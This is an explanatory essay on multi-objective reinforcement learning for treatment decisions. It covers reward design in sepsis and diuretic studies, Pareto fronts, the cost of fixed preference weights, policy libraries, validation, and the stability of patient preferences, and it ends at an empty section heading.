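# Fixed reward weights and changing clinical priorities: multi-objective reinforcement learning for treatment decisions

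## How does reinforcement learning turn patient records into treatment advice?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program learns which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to good and bad events. The method is best known for its successes in games such as Go. Medical treatment is also a sequence of decisions. A doctor gives a drug, watches how the patient responds and decides again, and the outcome that matters may come days or weeks later. Researchers have therefore applied the method to sepsis, mechanical ventilation, sedation, diabetes and cancer, usually by training a program on the records of patients whom doctors have already treated.

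Doctors, however, usually want a patient not only to survive but also to have little pain, suffer few side effects and go home soon. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the designer has to combine these goals into one before training, usually by giving each a fixed weight, whereas multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the goals separate.

### One patient, four hours at a time

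A woman is in intensive care with sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage her organs. Her *state* is a description of her condition at one moment, including her age, earlier illnesses, blood pressure and latest laboratory results. An *action* is a treatment clinicians give her. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) divided the records of such patients into four-hour windows and represented each window as a list of 48 numbers. It distinguished 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Level 0 means none. Four hours later the woman is in a new state, which depends on the old state, the treatment and chance. The designer's formula assigns a *reward* to the step, for example a positive one if she has improved and a negative one if she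 has deteriorated.

The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the stay, with later rewards counting less. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of successive steps, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value.

A *policy* is a rule that maps a patient's current state to a treatment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review of 21 studies, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) compare a policy to a clinical protocol, but say a policy can use far more detail about the individual. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

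Many systems get there through Q-values. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the policy governs every decision afterwards. With correct Q-values for the best policy, advice would be simple: look up the 25 numbers that belong to the woman's present state and choose the treatment with the largest. Nobody knows these numbers at the start. Q-learning, one of the algorithms that Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out, begins with guesses and corrects them one step at a time by the Bellman update:

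Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the patient's state, a the treatment given in that state, r the reward that followed and s′ the next state. a′ is any treatment available in s′, "max" picks the highest Q-value among those treatments, and γ is the discount factor. The square bracket contains the gap between the old estimate and a better informed one. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value on the left. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the window brings no reward, and the best treatment in the next state has a Q-value of 10. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the gap is 9.9 − 4 = 5.9, and the estimate moves to 4.59. Over many thousands of updates, the effect of the final outcome, survival or death, spreads backwards from the last window of a stay to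 the first. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network replaces it and can estimate Q-values for states that were not in the training data.

### Learning from records alone

A program can learn Go by playing millions of games and losing most of them, but trying out doses on intensive care patients to see what happens would be unethical. Clinical work therefore relies on *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from past records alone.

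Q-learning in its table form reaches the correct values only if every combination of state and treatment keeps recurring, and hospital records do not meet that condition. Doctors do not leave patients in septic shock untreated, for example, so the records show little of what would happen if they did. The program has to extrapolate for rare or absent combinations, and as Riachi and colleagues explain, its estimates then tend to be too high. The "max" in the update makes this worse because it selects the inflated values and passes them back to earlier states. In a game, the program would try the overrated move, lose, and correct its estimate, but it cannot test treatments when it learns only from records, so the error remains. The usual remedies restrict the policy to treatments that clinicians gave in similar states, or lower the estimated value of combinations that the records cover thinly.

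Such restrictions don't remove confounding, the other weakness of patient records. Doctors treat the sickest patients differently, often for reasons that aren't recorded in the database, so a drug reserved for dying patients can appear to cause their deaths.

Much of the current work uses MIMIC-IV, a database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It holds 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people admitted between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). One part contains hospital-wide laboratory results, prescriptions, records of the drugs staff gave, diagnoses and billing codes. The other comes from the intensive care units' bedside system and contains infusions, fluid outputs, procedures and charted observations. The curators removed names and shifted each patient's dates by a random offset, which preserves the time between events in a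 stay. They deliberately did not clean the data, so implausible values remain. Researchers get access after training in human research and signing a data use agreement.

Researchers can compute both survival and length of stay from these tables. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier release with 73,181 intensive care stays, of which 11.6 per cent ended in death in hospital. The mean hospital stay was 11.0 days. The database also records deaths up to a year after discharge. Researchers have to write the reward themselves, because the database does not contain one.

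### How published systems state their goal

The simplest way is to reward only survival. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied loop diuretics, drugs that relieve fluid on the lungs by making the kidneys excrete salt and water. Doctors disagree about when to start and stop them. The data covered 36,570 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2019 of adults who came through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen, whether or not they went to intensive care. The action was a daily decision on whether to give a loop diuretic. A live discharge earned 100 points at the end of the stay, and a death cost 100. Every earlier step scored zero, and the discount factor γ was 0.99.

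Ignoring discounting, the average score is 100 minus 200 times the death rate, so the doctors' mortality of 6.2 per cent in the 2019 test data corresponds to about 87.6 points. Lee and colleagues' policy scored 88.6, or an estimated mortality of 5.7 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval for the improvement just includes zero. The policy sorted patients into 60 states. It left the decision to the clinicians in 36, recommended the clinicians' majority choice in 22, and departed from that choice in only two. In those two it recommended the diuretic, which clinicians had given about a third of the time.

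The score accounts for length of stay only slightly, through the discount, which makes a live discharge a week away worth about 93 points instead of 100. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward based only on survival leaves no room for secondary goals such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. It also gives the program very little to learn from, because it provides only one number at the end of a long chain of decisions.

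In an early sepsis system from 2017, Raghu and colleagues gave +15 for survival and −15 for death, and added a smaller reward after every four-hour window. The smaller reward was based on the SOFA score, which grades organ failure, and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissue lacks oxygen. Each one-point rise in the SOFA score subtracted 0.125 from the reward, and each one-point fall added 0.125. A score that stayed the same above zero subtracted 0.025. For lactate, they put the change through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out at the extremes, and multiplied the result by −2. If a patient's SOFA score rose by two and her lactate rose by one unit, the reward for that window would be −0.25 − 1.52, or about −1.77.

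Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients, aiming to keep the intermediate rewards small relative to the final one. The coefficients also determine how much changes in lactate count relative to changes in the organ failure score. The largest possible lactate penalty, 2 points, equals the penalty for a 16-point jump in the organ failure score. A panel of intensive care doctors might agree with that weighting, but the paper doesn't mention consulting one.

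The intermediate rewards may also have had side effects. For the most severely ill patients, the learned policy differed from the doctors', which Raghu and colleagues attributed to the small number of such cases. Riachi and colleagues report another explanation, from Gottesman and colleagues, for why policies from this line of work treated severe sepsis less aggressively. In the records, very sick patients received aggressive treatment and incurred penalties for their high SOFA scores. Hardly any such patients went untreated, so the learning algorithm associated the penalties with the treatment.

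Recent systems still add goals together. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained a policy on 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV to suggest hourly doses of painkillers and sedatives. Its reward subtracts the patient's average reported pain and a penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge, each multiplied by its own weight. They required the weight on death to be larger, so that no amount of pain relief could make up for a death. They chose the exact ratio, ten to one, along with the neural networks' technical settings, by how well the networks fitted held-out data. That method is sensible for settings such as the learning rate, but strange for deciding how much a patient's life should count against pain.

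### How near such policies are to the bedside

Zhao (2026) concludes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that most reported progress "remains far from routine intervention". The paper ranks evidence in six steps, from lowest to highest: a clinically sensible statement of the problem, checks on the data, estimates of the policy's value, stress tests, prospective studies in working hospitals, and monitoring after launch. Most published work is on the lower steps. Studies in acute care typically learn a treatment policy from one or two intensive care databases, then use the same kind of records to estimate how well it would have done, a procedure called off-policy evaluation.

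A table of earlier work in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) marks policies for ventilation, sedation, sepsis and chemotherapy as "Retrospective evaluation only". Researchers who publish new policies tend to acknowledge this limitation. Lee and colleagues call retrospective evaluation a preliminary step, useful for finding policies that deserve a prospective study. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (August 2026) describes its learned policy for herbal prescriptions as hypothesis-generating.

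Zhao's review makes clear that the typical treatment policy has never guided a patient's care, but there are exceptions. Phone-based programmes that prompt people to exercise or take their medicine often do randomise, although they mostly measure short-term behaviour rather than lasting health. Zhao also cites a 2014 study that tested automatic control of an anaesthetic on human volunteers. The review is selective and covers the literature through 2025, so it may have missed a hospital trial.

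### Two goals, two numbers

Multi-objective reinforcement learning changes the reward but keeps most of the rest of the method. Each goal becomes an *objective* with its own reward, so every step yields a list of numbers, the *reward vector*, instead of a single number. For the woman with sepsis, the list might have one entry for survival and one for a short stay. The policy's *value vector* is the discounted sum of these reward vectors over a patient's stay, averaged over many patients. It measures how well the policy does on each objective separately.

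The usual way to turn the vector into a single score is the *weighted sum*, also called linear scalarization, which multiplies each objective's value by a weight and adds the results. With *preference weights* w for survival and 1 − w for short stay, the score is w × (survival value) + (1 − w) × (short-stay value). Weighting the rewards at every step gives the same result as weighting the totals at the end, so the weighted sum fits easily into ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer applies the weights to each reward, and the algorithm then has a single number to maximise.

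Without weights, some policies cannot be ranked against each other. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that policies can be fully ranked when each has a single value, but only partially ranked when each has a vector of values. This partial ranking is based on *Pareto dominance*. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the *Pareto front* is the set of outcome vectors that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve.

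Four invented policies show how this works. Both objectives are scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The second-to-last column uses w = 0.7, the weight on survival in an example from *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025).

| Policy | Survival | Short stay | Weighted sum at w = 0.7 | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.720 | Yes |
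| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.740 | Yes |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.660 | Yes |
| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.675 | No: B dominates it |

Training on this weighted sum would find B but not A or C. The score alone can also be misleading. D scores higher than C, but nobody has a reason to choose D because B is better on both outcomes, while C is a reasonable choice for someone who cares mostly about a short stay. Zhao recommends reporting the whole front whenever combining the outcomes would involve a contested trade-off.

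Hayes and colleagues object to the single score for several reasons. Designers tend to adjust the weights by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable, so they see only some of the possible policies. They also make a choice that belongs to the people who will live with the result. A doctor who sees the score drop by 3 points can't work out from that number which goal suffered. And when people change their minds, someone has to train the policy again.

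Bansal and Sharma base their argument about intensive care on this last objection, that a policy trained on fixed weights cannot adapt when clinical priorities change. They claim that multi-objective learning makes the trade-off adjustable because it learns policies along the whole Pareto front and lets the clinician set the preference weights when the policy is in use.

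## Why does a policy trained on one weighted sum fail when priorities change?

The argument against fixed weights has four premises:

1. The objectives conflict, so no policy is best on all of them.
2. Priorities differ between users or change over time.
3. The designer does not know the priorities at training.
4. Adapting a policy afterwards is costly.

If any of these is false, a single weighted sum may serve perfectly well.

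Treatment goals often conflict. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, consider drug trials that measure both symptoms and side effects. A policy that minimises symptoms tends to choose aggressive drugs, while one that minimises side effects tends to choose milder, less effective ones. If the same drug were best for both, the weights would make no difference. Whether priorities vary in practice is an empirical question, but some methods already allow for it. For example, *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) lets a patient's preferences change between stages of treatment.

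The argument depends on designers not knowing the weights. Patients, doctors and families choose treatments based on preferences that, as Lizotte and colleagues note, analysts do not know when they analyse the data. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning could solve the problem if designers knew the weights in advance and the weights never changed. For example, a hospital that had permanently fixed how many bed days a life is worth would need only one policy. Designers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the reward from what doctors did. According to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), researchers have used it for sepsis and mechanical ventilation. But it recovers the priorities of the doctors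 in the records, which may differ from the next user's.

Even if all four premises hold, a fixed policy fails only when the priorities change enough, and simple algebra gives the threshold.

### The score of a fixed policy is a straight line

Let S be a policy's value on survival and L its value on short stay. Neither depends on how anyone weighs the two goals. The policy's weighted sum is

wS + (1 − w)L = L + w(S − L).

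This is a straight line in w with slope S − L, running from L when only short stay counts to S when only survival counts.

Every policy has its own line, and the best achievable score at a given w is the height of the highest line there. These highest points, for all w from 0 to 1, form the *upper envelope* of the lines. The envelope is convex, meaning it never rises above the chord between two of its points. To prove this, take two weights u and v and a weight m = λu + (1 − λ)v, with λ between 0 and 1. Let π be the best policy at m. Because the score of π is a straight line, its score at m is λ times its score at u plus (1 − λ) times its score at v. The score of π at u and at v is no higher than the best achievable score there. So the best score at m is at most λ times the best score at u plus (1 − λ) times the best score at v, which is the height of the chord at m.

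With a finite number of policies, the envelope consists of straight pieces that meet at corners, where the best policy changes. The line of a policy trained at one weight touches the envelope at that weight and lies on or below it everywhere else. At any other weight, the gap between the line and the envelope is the value that a user with those priorities loses. Barrett and Narayanan (2008) used this geometry in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* to build an algorithm that finds the best policy for every weight at once.

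### What a mismatched weight costs

Lizotte and colleagues illustrate the envelope with four pairs of numbers, which are the rewards of four treatments at the last decision in a trial. Here, the same pairs serve as hypothetical values of four whole policies on short stay and survival.

| Policy | Short stay | Survival | Score | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
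| Fast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6w | **0.74** | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1w | 0.51 | **0.55** | **0.57** | 0.59 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5w | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | **0.65** |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1w | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Fast and Middle score the same when 0.8 − 0.6w = 0.5 + 0.1w, which gives w = 3/7, or about 0.43. Middle and Slow score the same when 0.5 + 0.1w = 0.2 + 0.5w, which gives w = 0.75. Fast is therefore best when w is below 0.43, Middle when it is between 0.43 and 0.75, and Slow when it is above 0.75. Weak is never best, because it scores 0.2 less than Middle at every w.

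Suppose a designer trains at w = 0.5 and gets Middle. A user whose weight on survival is 0.7 loses nothing, since Middle is still the best policy. At 0.9, Middle gives 0.59 and Slow would give 0.65, a loss of 0.06. At 0.1, the loss is 0.74 − 0.51 = 0.23. Until the next switch point, the loss is the distance past the last one times the difference between the two policies' slopes, which is 0.15 × 0.4 at 0.9 and about 0.33 × 0.7 at 0.1.

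A fixed policy therefore serves its users worse only when their priorities cross a switch point. In this example, a policy trained at w = 0.7 also suits someone who weighs the two goals equally, because both weights lead to Middle. Bansal and Sharma overlook this when they argue that such a policy is of no use to that person. In other problems the same change in weight could matter a great deal. Barrett and Narayanan describe a guinea pig in a maze with four stashes of food, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) in hay and carrot. The switch points are at 0.4 and 0.6, so the (0.6, 0.6) stash, which suits an animal with balanced tastes, is best over only a fifth of the range. An animal that cares only about hay would get 0.6 from that stash instead of 1 from the hay stash.

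Because each policy's score is a straight line in w, its average score over many users equals its score at their average weight. The best single policy for a mixed group is therefore the one trained at that average. If half the users have w = 0.1 and half have w = 0.9, the average weight is 0.5 and the best single policy is Middle, which scores 0.55 on average. Giving each half its own best policy would raise the average score to 0.695. But if everyone's weight lies between 0.45 and 0.70, choosing a policy for each user gains nothing, because Middle is already the best policy for all of them.

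### Weights are not priorities

The switch points depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the designer halves the scale of the short-stay score, so the four values become 0.4, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.15, while the patients and treatments stay the same. Fast now scores 0.4 − 0.2w and Middle scores 0.25 + 0.35w, so the first switch point falls from 0.43 to 0.27, and the second falls from 0.75 to 0.60. A designer who trains with a survival weight of 0.7 now gets Slow instead of Middle, with more survivors and longer stays, although the weight has not changed.

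What does have a stable meaning is an exchange rate. At a switch point,

w / (1 − w) = short stay given up / survival gained.

Moving from Fast to Middle lowers the short-stay score by 0.3 and raises the survival score by 0.4, a ratio of 0.75. The weight w at which w / (1 − w) equals this ratio is 3/7. Halving the scale of the stay score halves the ratio.

Suppose the survival score is the share of patients who live, and each extra day in hospital subtracts 0.05 from the short-stay score. A weight of w = 0.5 sounds even-handed, but the policy would trade five more deaths per 100 patients for an average stay one day shorter. If each day subtracts only 0.025, the same weight trades 2.5 deaths for that day. A clinician who sets the weight to 0.5 cannot know which of these trades she has chosen unless she knows the scales.

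Outcomes also don't change in proportion to the weights. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power plant operator who wants to double average output and finds that doubling the reward for output does not achieve this. In the worked example, raising w from 0.45 to 0.74 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.74 to 0.76 increases survival from 0.6 to 0.7 and reduces short stay from 0.5 to 0.2. It is therefore better to show users the outcomes of the available policies than to have them choose a weight without knowing its effects.

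### Why not train again?

A hospital whose priorities change could retrain the policy. In offline reinforcement learning this needs no new patients, since the developers only have to recompute the rewards from the same records and run the algorithm again.

The computation can be very fast. Lizotte and colleagues simulated trials with 1,290 patients, three decision points and three treatments, modelled on STAR\*D, a large trial of treatments for depression. On a 2010-era computer, their method took a median of 5.7 seconds to calculate the first-stage values for every weight. Neural networks take longer, often hours. That is fast enough for a hospital that revises its goals once a year, but too slow for retraining at the bedside for each patient.

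Abels and colleagues argue that retraining is too slow for a program that must keep acting while the weights change, as a mining company might when ore prices move. Every poor decision the program makes while relearning counts against its performance. Its memory is also full of experience gathered under the old weights, which can hamper learning for the new ones. A treatment policy that learns offline does not have to treat patients while it relearns, but the memory problem has a counterpart in hospital records. Doctors chose the recorded treatments according to their own priorities, so the records may contain few examples of a treatment that makes sense only under unusual weights.

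Developers also don't have to retrain from scratch. They can store old policies with their value vectors and start from whichever scores best under the new weights. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a more elaborate method. It uses information from existing policies about the new reward to calculate upper and lower bounds on the new Q-values, and before learning begins it discards actions that the bounds rule out. If the starting bounds are correct, the method still finds the best policy, and it was substantially more efficient than the alternatives tested. However, it works only for discrete states and actions, and many clinical measurements are continuous.

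### Models that overfit one reward

Some systems first learn a *transition model*, which predicts a patient's next state from the present state and the treatment, and then use it to plan a policy. A drug acts on the body in the same way whatever the priorities are, so when priorities change, the developers could keep the model and only repeat the planning. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong.

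The usual way to fit a transition model is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible under the model. *Decision-focused* learning instead selects the model that produces the policy with the most reward when used for planning. A simple model cannot get everything right, and decision-focused learning makes it accurate about the things that affect the reward, though it can be badly wrong about whatever the reward ignores.

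In a toy problem from the paper, each step moves an agent 1.5 units in one direction or 5 units in another, but the model can represent only one step length. If the reward depends only on the first direction, decision-focused learning settles near 1.5, while maximum likelihood settles on the average, 3.25. The reward for the second direction rises up to 13 units and then drops to −201. Once that reward also counts, a planner that assumes steps of 1.5 units overshoots 13 units, because each step in that direction is actually 5. Sharma and colleagues lowered the weight on the first reward by only 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, and performance fell sharply.

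They also give a theorem that bounds how far the policy's value falls short of the best value. At the training weight, the bound is the model's error divided by (1 − γ). At any other weight, it is γr/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, that comes to 9,900, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee away from the training weight, but it doesn't prove that the model does badly there, so evidence of that has to come from experiments.

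One experiment simulated chemotherapy for slow-growing brain tumours, rewarding tumour shrinkage and penalising drug concentration. The researchers trained with a weight of 0.75 on shrinkage and tested at weights from 0.5 to 1. With only four to six doses allowed, the decision-focused model's policies shrank tumours by about 20 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for a more robust model. With many doses, both reached about 50 per cent. Several decision-focused models with equal training scores differed widely at other weights, so a developer could not have identified the better ones from the training score alone.

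The other medical test used MIMIC-IV records of 5,939 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Training rewarded only good blood pressure and kidney function. When the weight shifted towards oxygen levels and consciousness, the estimated performance of the decision-focused model dropped significantly. The maximum likelihood model was less sensitive to the weights but performed poorly overall. These results are off-policy estimates with only four possible actions, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it would be on a ward.

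The robust model is instead trained to maximise the average score over a range of weights, while keeping the score at the original weight above a set level. Designers must therefore know the plausible range of priorities in advance, and the method still computes a separate policy for each weight. Sharma and colleagues value simple models because clinicians can inspect them, yet their robust model contains relationships that they know to be false. In the chemotherapy simulator, the model makes the next drug concentration depend on tumour size, although tumour size has no effect on it. A clinician who inspected the model would have good reason to object, even though its policies work better.

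A similar problem appears in MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that plans with a model trained to predict value instead of to reproduce its surroundings. He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that this model is poor at evaluating policies it has not encountered in training, and a new set of weights usually requires a new policy. MuZero partly compensates by steering its search towards moves for which the model is more accurate. Voelcker and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), found that such models are systematically miscalibrated when conditions shift. Accurate prediction alone does not solve the problem. The survey also cites simulated robot tasks in which the correlation between a model's likelihood and the resulting reward was as low as 0.07. Developers who expect priorities to change should therefore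 test the model at the new weights before reusing it.

### A small library of policies

Another option is to train several policies in advance and switch between them. In the worked example, Fast, Middle and Slow cover every weight from 0 to 1. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) proposed this approach in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a few policies may cover infinitely many weights well, and supported it with tests on network routing and one other task. Later examples also have few policies worth keeping. A grid world by Barrett and Narayanan, with two resources to collect and enemies to avoid, has six, and the mining game of Abels and colleagues has seven.

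Clinical problems could need many more policies. In the worst case, every possible policy is best for some weight. Even the diuretic problem studied by Lee and colleagues, with a yes-or-no decision in each of 60 patient states, has 2⁶⁰ possible policies, more than a billion billion. A break point is a weight at which the best later treatment changes for some patient. The simulated trials of Lizotte and colleagues stayed far below their theoretical maximum of about 15 million break points, but still had a median of 3,160.

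Most of those changes probably matter little, because each policy's weighted score is a straight line in the weight w. At its own training weight, a stored policy scores at least as high as any other policy, and as w moves away, the difference between their scores changes only as fast as their slopes differ. If both objectives run from 0 to 1, two slopes differ by at most 2. With eleven policies trained at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, every user's weight is within 0.05 of a training weight. Using the nearest stored policy therefore loses at most 0.1 compared with the best policy for that user, provided that training found the best policy each time. The number of policies needed grows quickly with more objectives. Steps of 0.1 require 66 policies for three objectives and 1,001 for five.

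Bansal and Sharma say that one advantage of multi-objective learning is that it avoids training a separate model for each set of weights. With two objectives, that saving is modest. A library of separately trained models is itself a simple multi-objective method, because it keeps the outcomes separate and leaves the choice to the user. If a library worked well, that would be as much evidence against a single fixed policy as the success of a more complicated method, and anyone proposing a more complicated method would need to show that it works better.

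### The cost of checking each policy

Computing time is likely to cost much less than validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. According to its guidance on AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites.

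Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, along with the methods for validating them and an assessment of their impact. After approval, it can make the covered changes without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports one of the agency's examples, an intensive care alarm that the manufacturer retrains to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity at least as high. New preference weights fit this pattern less neatly. The retrained alarm is an improvement by the original standard, whereas a policy retrained to favour short stays may well do worse on survival by design.

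An adjustable policy that recommends one treatment at w = 0.1 and another at w = 0.9 needs evidence for both, even if it was trained only once. A small library of policies is easier to evaluate. Once researchers have estimated a policy's survival and short-stay values, they can calculate its score at every weight, so three policies need three evaluations. An adjustable policy whose advice can change at any weight between 0 and 1 may need many more.

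Sharing data between evaluations would help. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the policies are similar enough, the number of samples needed to evaluate all of them does not grow with the number of policies. Those samples must come from running a specially designed policy, which in a hospital means treating patients with it. Using existing records avoids this, but the guarantee for each policy then depends on how much its behaviour overlaps with the data, as *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) points out. A policy for unusual priorities will often depart furthest from what doctors did, and its estimate will then be the least reliable.

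## Do clinical priorities differ and shift, and who states them?

An adjustable policy is useful only if the people it serves have priorities on different sides of a switch point. Priorities might vary because patients want different things, because a patient changes her mind during an illness, or because the hospital fills up. Surveys give good evidence that patients differ. The evidence that individual patients change their minds is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and doctors in a crowded hospital can decide differently even if their values haven't changed.

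### Patients disagree, mostly about disability

*Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) surveyed 226 people aged 60 or over who had cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease and a limited life expectancy. Each question described a treatment's burden (the length of the hospital stay, the amount of testing and the invasiveness of the procedures), its possible outcome and the likelihood of that outcome. The alternative was always death from the disease. Nearly everyone (98.7 per cent) would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health. Of these people, 11.2 per cent would refuse it if the burden were high, 74.4 per cent would refuse treatment if they would survive with severe functional impairment, and 88.8 per cent would refuse if they would survive with cognitive impairment.

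About one patient in nine would give up survival to avoid a hard time in hospital, and probably fewer would do so just to shorten their stay. Far more would give it up to avoid disability. A policy that lets its user trade off only survival and length of stay omits disability, the outcome most of these patients would give up survival to avoid.

Time in hospital seems to matter more when it comes at the end of life. NEJM Journal Watch describes a US study of 180 seriously ill inpatients, 58 per cent of whom had already been in intensive care. *Seriously ill patients prefer shorter life to death in ICU, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the hypothetical choice they were given between living five more years and dying in intensive care after three weeks on a ventilator, and living four more years and dying at home. Eighty-six per cent chose the shorter life, and about 11 per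 cent would not trade any survival time.

The spread of opinion is clearest in *Health values of the seriously ill*, which covers 1,438 hospital patients with a projected six-month mortality of 50 per cent. Researchers asked patients how much time in excellent health would be worth as much to them as a year in their present state. The average answer was 8.8 months, but a weight based on that average would suit neither the 34.8 per cent who would not give up any time nor the 9 per cent who would have accepted two weeks or less in excellent health.

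All these choices were hypothetical. CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post from a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that many inpatients rated incontinence or dependence on a breathing machine as no better than death. It also warns against taking the ratings literally, because people focus on the one feature the question describes and often adapt to conditions they once thought intolerable. In the British sample of *Does context matter?*, the share of health states that came out as worse than death rose from 12.2 to 24.6 per cent when the question mentioned three months to live and limited support. This may be a sensible response to a different situation, but a weight obtained in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

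### How much does one patient's answer change?

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences for care near the end of life.

The review counted a patient as unstable if her answer changed even once, so ordinary inconsistency can make many patients look unstable. If patients' real preferences never changed, but they gave an untypical answer to a yes-or-no question one time in ten, 18 per cent would look unstable after two interviews and 52 per cent after seven, the most in any of the studies. Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each extra interview was associated with a rise of 7 percentage points in the share of unstable patients, while longer follow-up made no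 measurable difference. If priorities drifted steadily, longer follow-up should have revealed more change. Fifteen studies are too few to be sure, but the results fit inconsistent answers at least as well as changing priorities.

Some changes have recognisable causes. In individual studies from the review, patients who had recently been in hospital became more likely to want to die at home, and those who felt hopeless shifted towards preferring quality of life over longer life.

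*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* covers the preferences closest to the two objectives of the running example. It followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The share who rated extending life as important was 43 per cent at the start, 32 per cent at 12 weeks and 39 per cent at 24 weeks. Over the whole period, 61 per cent of participants gave a stable rating for extending life, compared with 81 per cent for staying out of hospital. The sample was small, with 64 people left at the end, but the results suggest that the weight on survival changes more than the weight on a short stay.

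Other data suggest that patients' preferences are more stable. Physician's Weekly reports on a survey that asked about 600 older Americans twice whether they would want life-prolonging treatment in a hypothetical terminal illness. When the illness involved severe disability, 86 per cent gave the same answer both times, compared with 76 per cent when it involved severe pain.

People may also change their answer because they have new information. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients* cites a study in which willingness to receive resuscitation after a cardiac arrest fell from 41 to 22 per cent once people learned that 10 to 17 per cent of patients survive it. They may have valued survival as much as before. If so, they needed a better estimate of the outcome, not a new reward weight. Any policy with sound value estimates could supply that estimate.

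Most of these studies measured change over months, whereas an intensive care stay usually lasts days. They support asking a patient again at each admission more than changing the weight between four-hour windows. Murali and colleagues mention a study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotions. A policy could follow such swings, but probably shouldn't when the decision is irreversible.

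### When the unit fills up

Crowding can change what doctors decide even if their values stay the same. Suppose one more day in intensive care would raise a patient's chance of survival by half a percentage point. She stays if the unit is half empty, because nobody else needs the bed. But if the unit is full, a day in that bed might raise an emergency department patient's chance by three points, and a doctor who cares equally about both patients will move the first one out.

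A designer who foresees this can include the unit's occupancy in the state and make the penalty for each bed day rise with it. The policy then adapts to crowding without anyone adjusting a weight. Predictable changes in hospital conditions are therefore a weaker argument for adjustable policies than disagreement between patients, which a designer cannot detect by measuring the ward.

### Relatives and doctors as stand-ins

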